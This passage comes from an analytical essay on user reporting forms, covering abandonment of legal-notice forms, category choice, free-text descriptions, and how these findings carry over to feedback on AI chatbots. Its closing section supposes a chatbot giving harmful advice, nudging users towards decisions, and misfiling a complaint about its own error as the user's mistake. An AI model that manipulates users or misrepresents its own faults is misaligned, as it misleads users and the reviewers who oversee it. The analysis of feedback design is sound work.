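One response is to keep the categories and help users choose. In the German survey, 80% said it was important that platforms explain the categories clearly. Explanations are easy to add, and the differences between Meta's, TikTok's and X's forms suggest that better menus could raise accuracy considerably. Having an AI assistant help users choose is riskier, because thousands of people using the same assistant will tend to make the same mistakes, and a platform could then no longer treat their reports as independent evidence about a post.

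The alternative is to let users describe the problem and leave the category to trained staff or software. Many interviewees in the German study wanted this. One said that people like him should only have to indicate "that something isn't right". Several organisations interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues had built their own reporting tools, some of which ask users for less information than the platforms do. According to Das NETTZ, users in some EU countries get an open text field from the start instead of a Facebook-style list of provisions.

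A shorter form without legal categories could be worthwhile even if staff classified reports less accurately than users do. Suppose 100 users start a long form, 27 give up, and the rest choose the right category 80% of the time. The platform receives 58 correctly classified reports. If only 4 users gave up on the shorter form, staff would have to classify just 61% of the 96 reports correctly to match that number. This calculation assumes that the form causes the difference in abandonment and that having to write a description deters no one, both of which are doubtful. An 18-year-old interviewee thought many people his age wouldn't bother to write anything.

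One regulator said that users' descriptions also often lack the information needed to judge a case. A post accusing a baker of poisoning customers may be defamatory or true, and "this is a horrible lie" doesn't help a reviewer find out which. Specific questions, such as "How do you know this is false?", would probably help more than an empty text box.

A further objection is that platforms benefit from classifying an ambiguous post as a breach of their rules, because they then avoid the duties that come with a legal notice. Some of the experts believed that platforms already prefer this. Das NETTZ recommends asking users in plain words whether they want to report a breach of the rules or something they believe is illegal, then offering a list of legal reasons and an optional text field. The plain question is the best part of this proposal, because it preserves users' rights without requiring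 them to know the criminal code. The list of legal reasons could be optional too.

None of these studies compared descriptions with user-chosen categories. To compare them directly, researchers could give people the same posts, randomly assign them to choose a category or describe the problem, and have reviewers classify the descriptions. Lawyers who hadn't seen the reports would supply the correct categories. Counting abandoned reports as failures would show which form produces more correct classifications overall.

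### Which findings apply to AI feedback

The 27% abandonment rate is a poor guide to abandonment of ordinary chatbot feedback forms, which lack much of what deters people from the legal route. A user who clicks thumbs-down doesn't accuse another person of a crime, sign a declaration or choose between sections of a criminal code. The rate is more relevant to the separate legal forms that some AI companies offer, which can also ask users to decide whether something breaks the law.

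Users' tendency to pick the first category that fits should carry over to reports about AI outputs, because it doesn't depend on legal knowledge. If "inaccurate" is at the top of the list, a tenant reporting the advice to ignore the gas alarm may tick it and never reach "harmful". Developers could test for this by showing the categories in random order and checking whether the counts change.

Plausible wrong suggestions are probably a problem for AI feedback too, though the effect may be larger or smaller. Few people know German criminal law well enough to reject a related provision that doesn't apply. A tenant who has just read "two months" in the lease has better grounds to reject the suggestion that the notice period was "made up". Users who only sense that a chatbot is pushing them towards a decision have much less evidence, and they might accept "too long" or "wrong tone" if an assistant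 suggested it with a confident reason.

The case for letting users describe the fault is stronger with chatbots than on social media, because the chatbot's developer may have the whole conversation, including the lease. A reviewer could confirm a source contradiction from the comment "it's two months in my file" without asking the tenant for anything else. Software could do some of this sorting, but relying on the model that wrote the answer would be unwise. If it misread the lease once, it may misread it again and file the complaint as a user's mistake.
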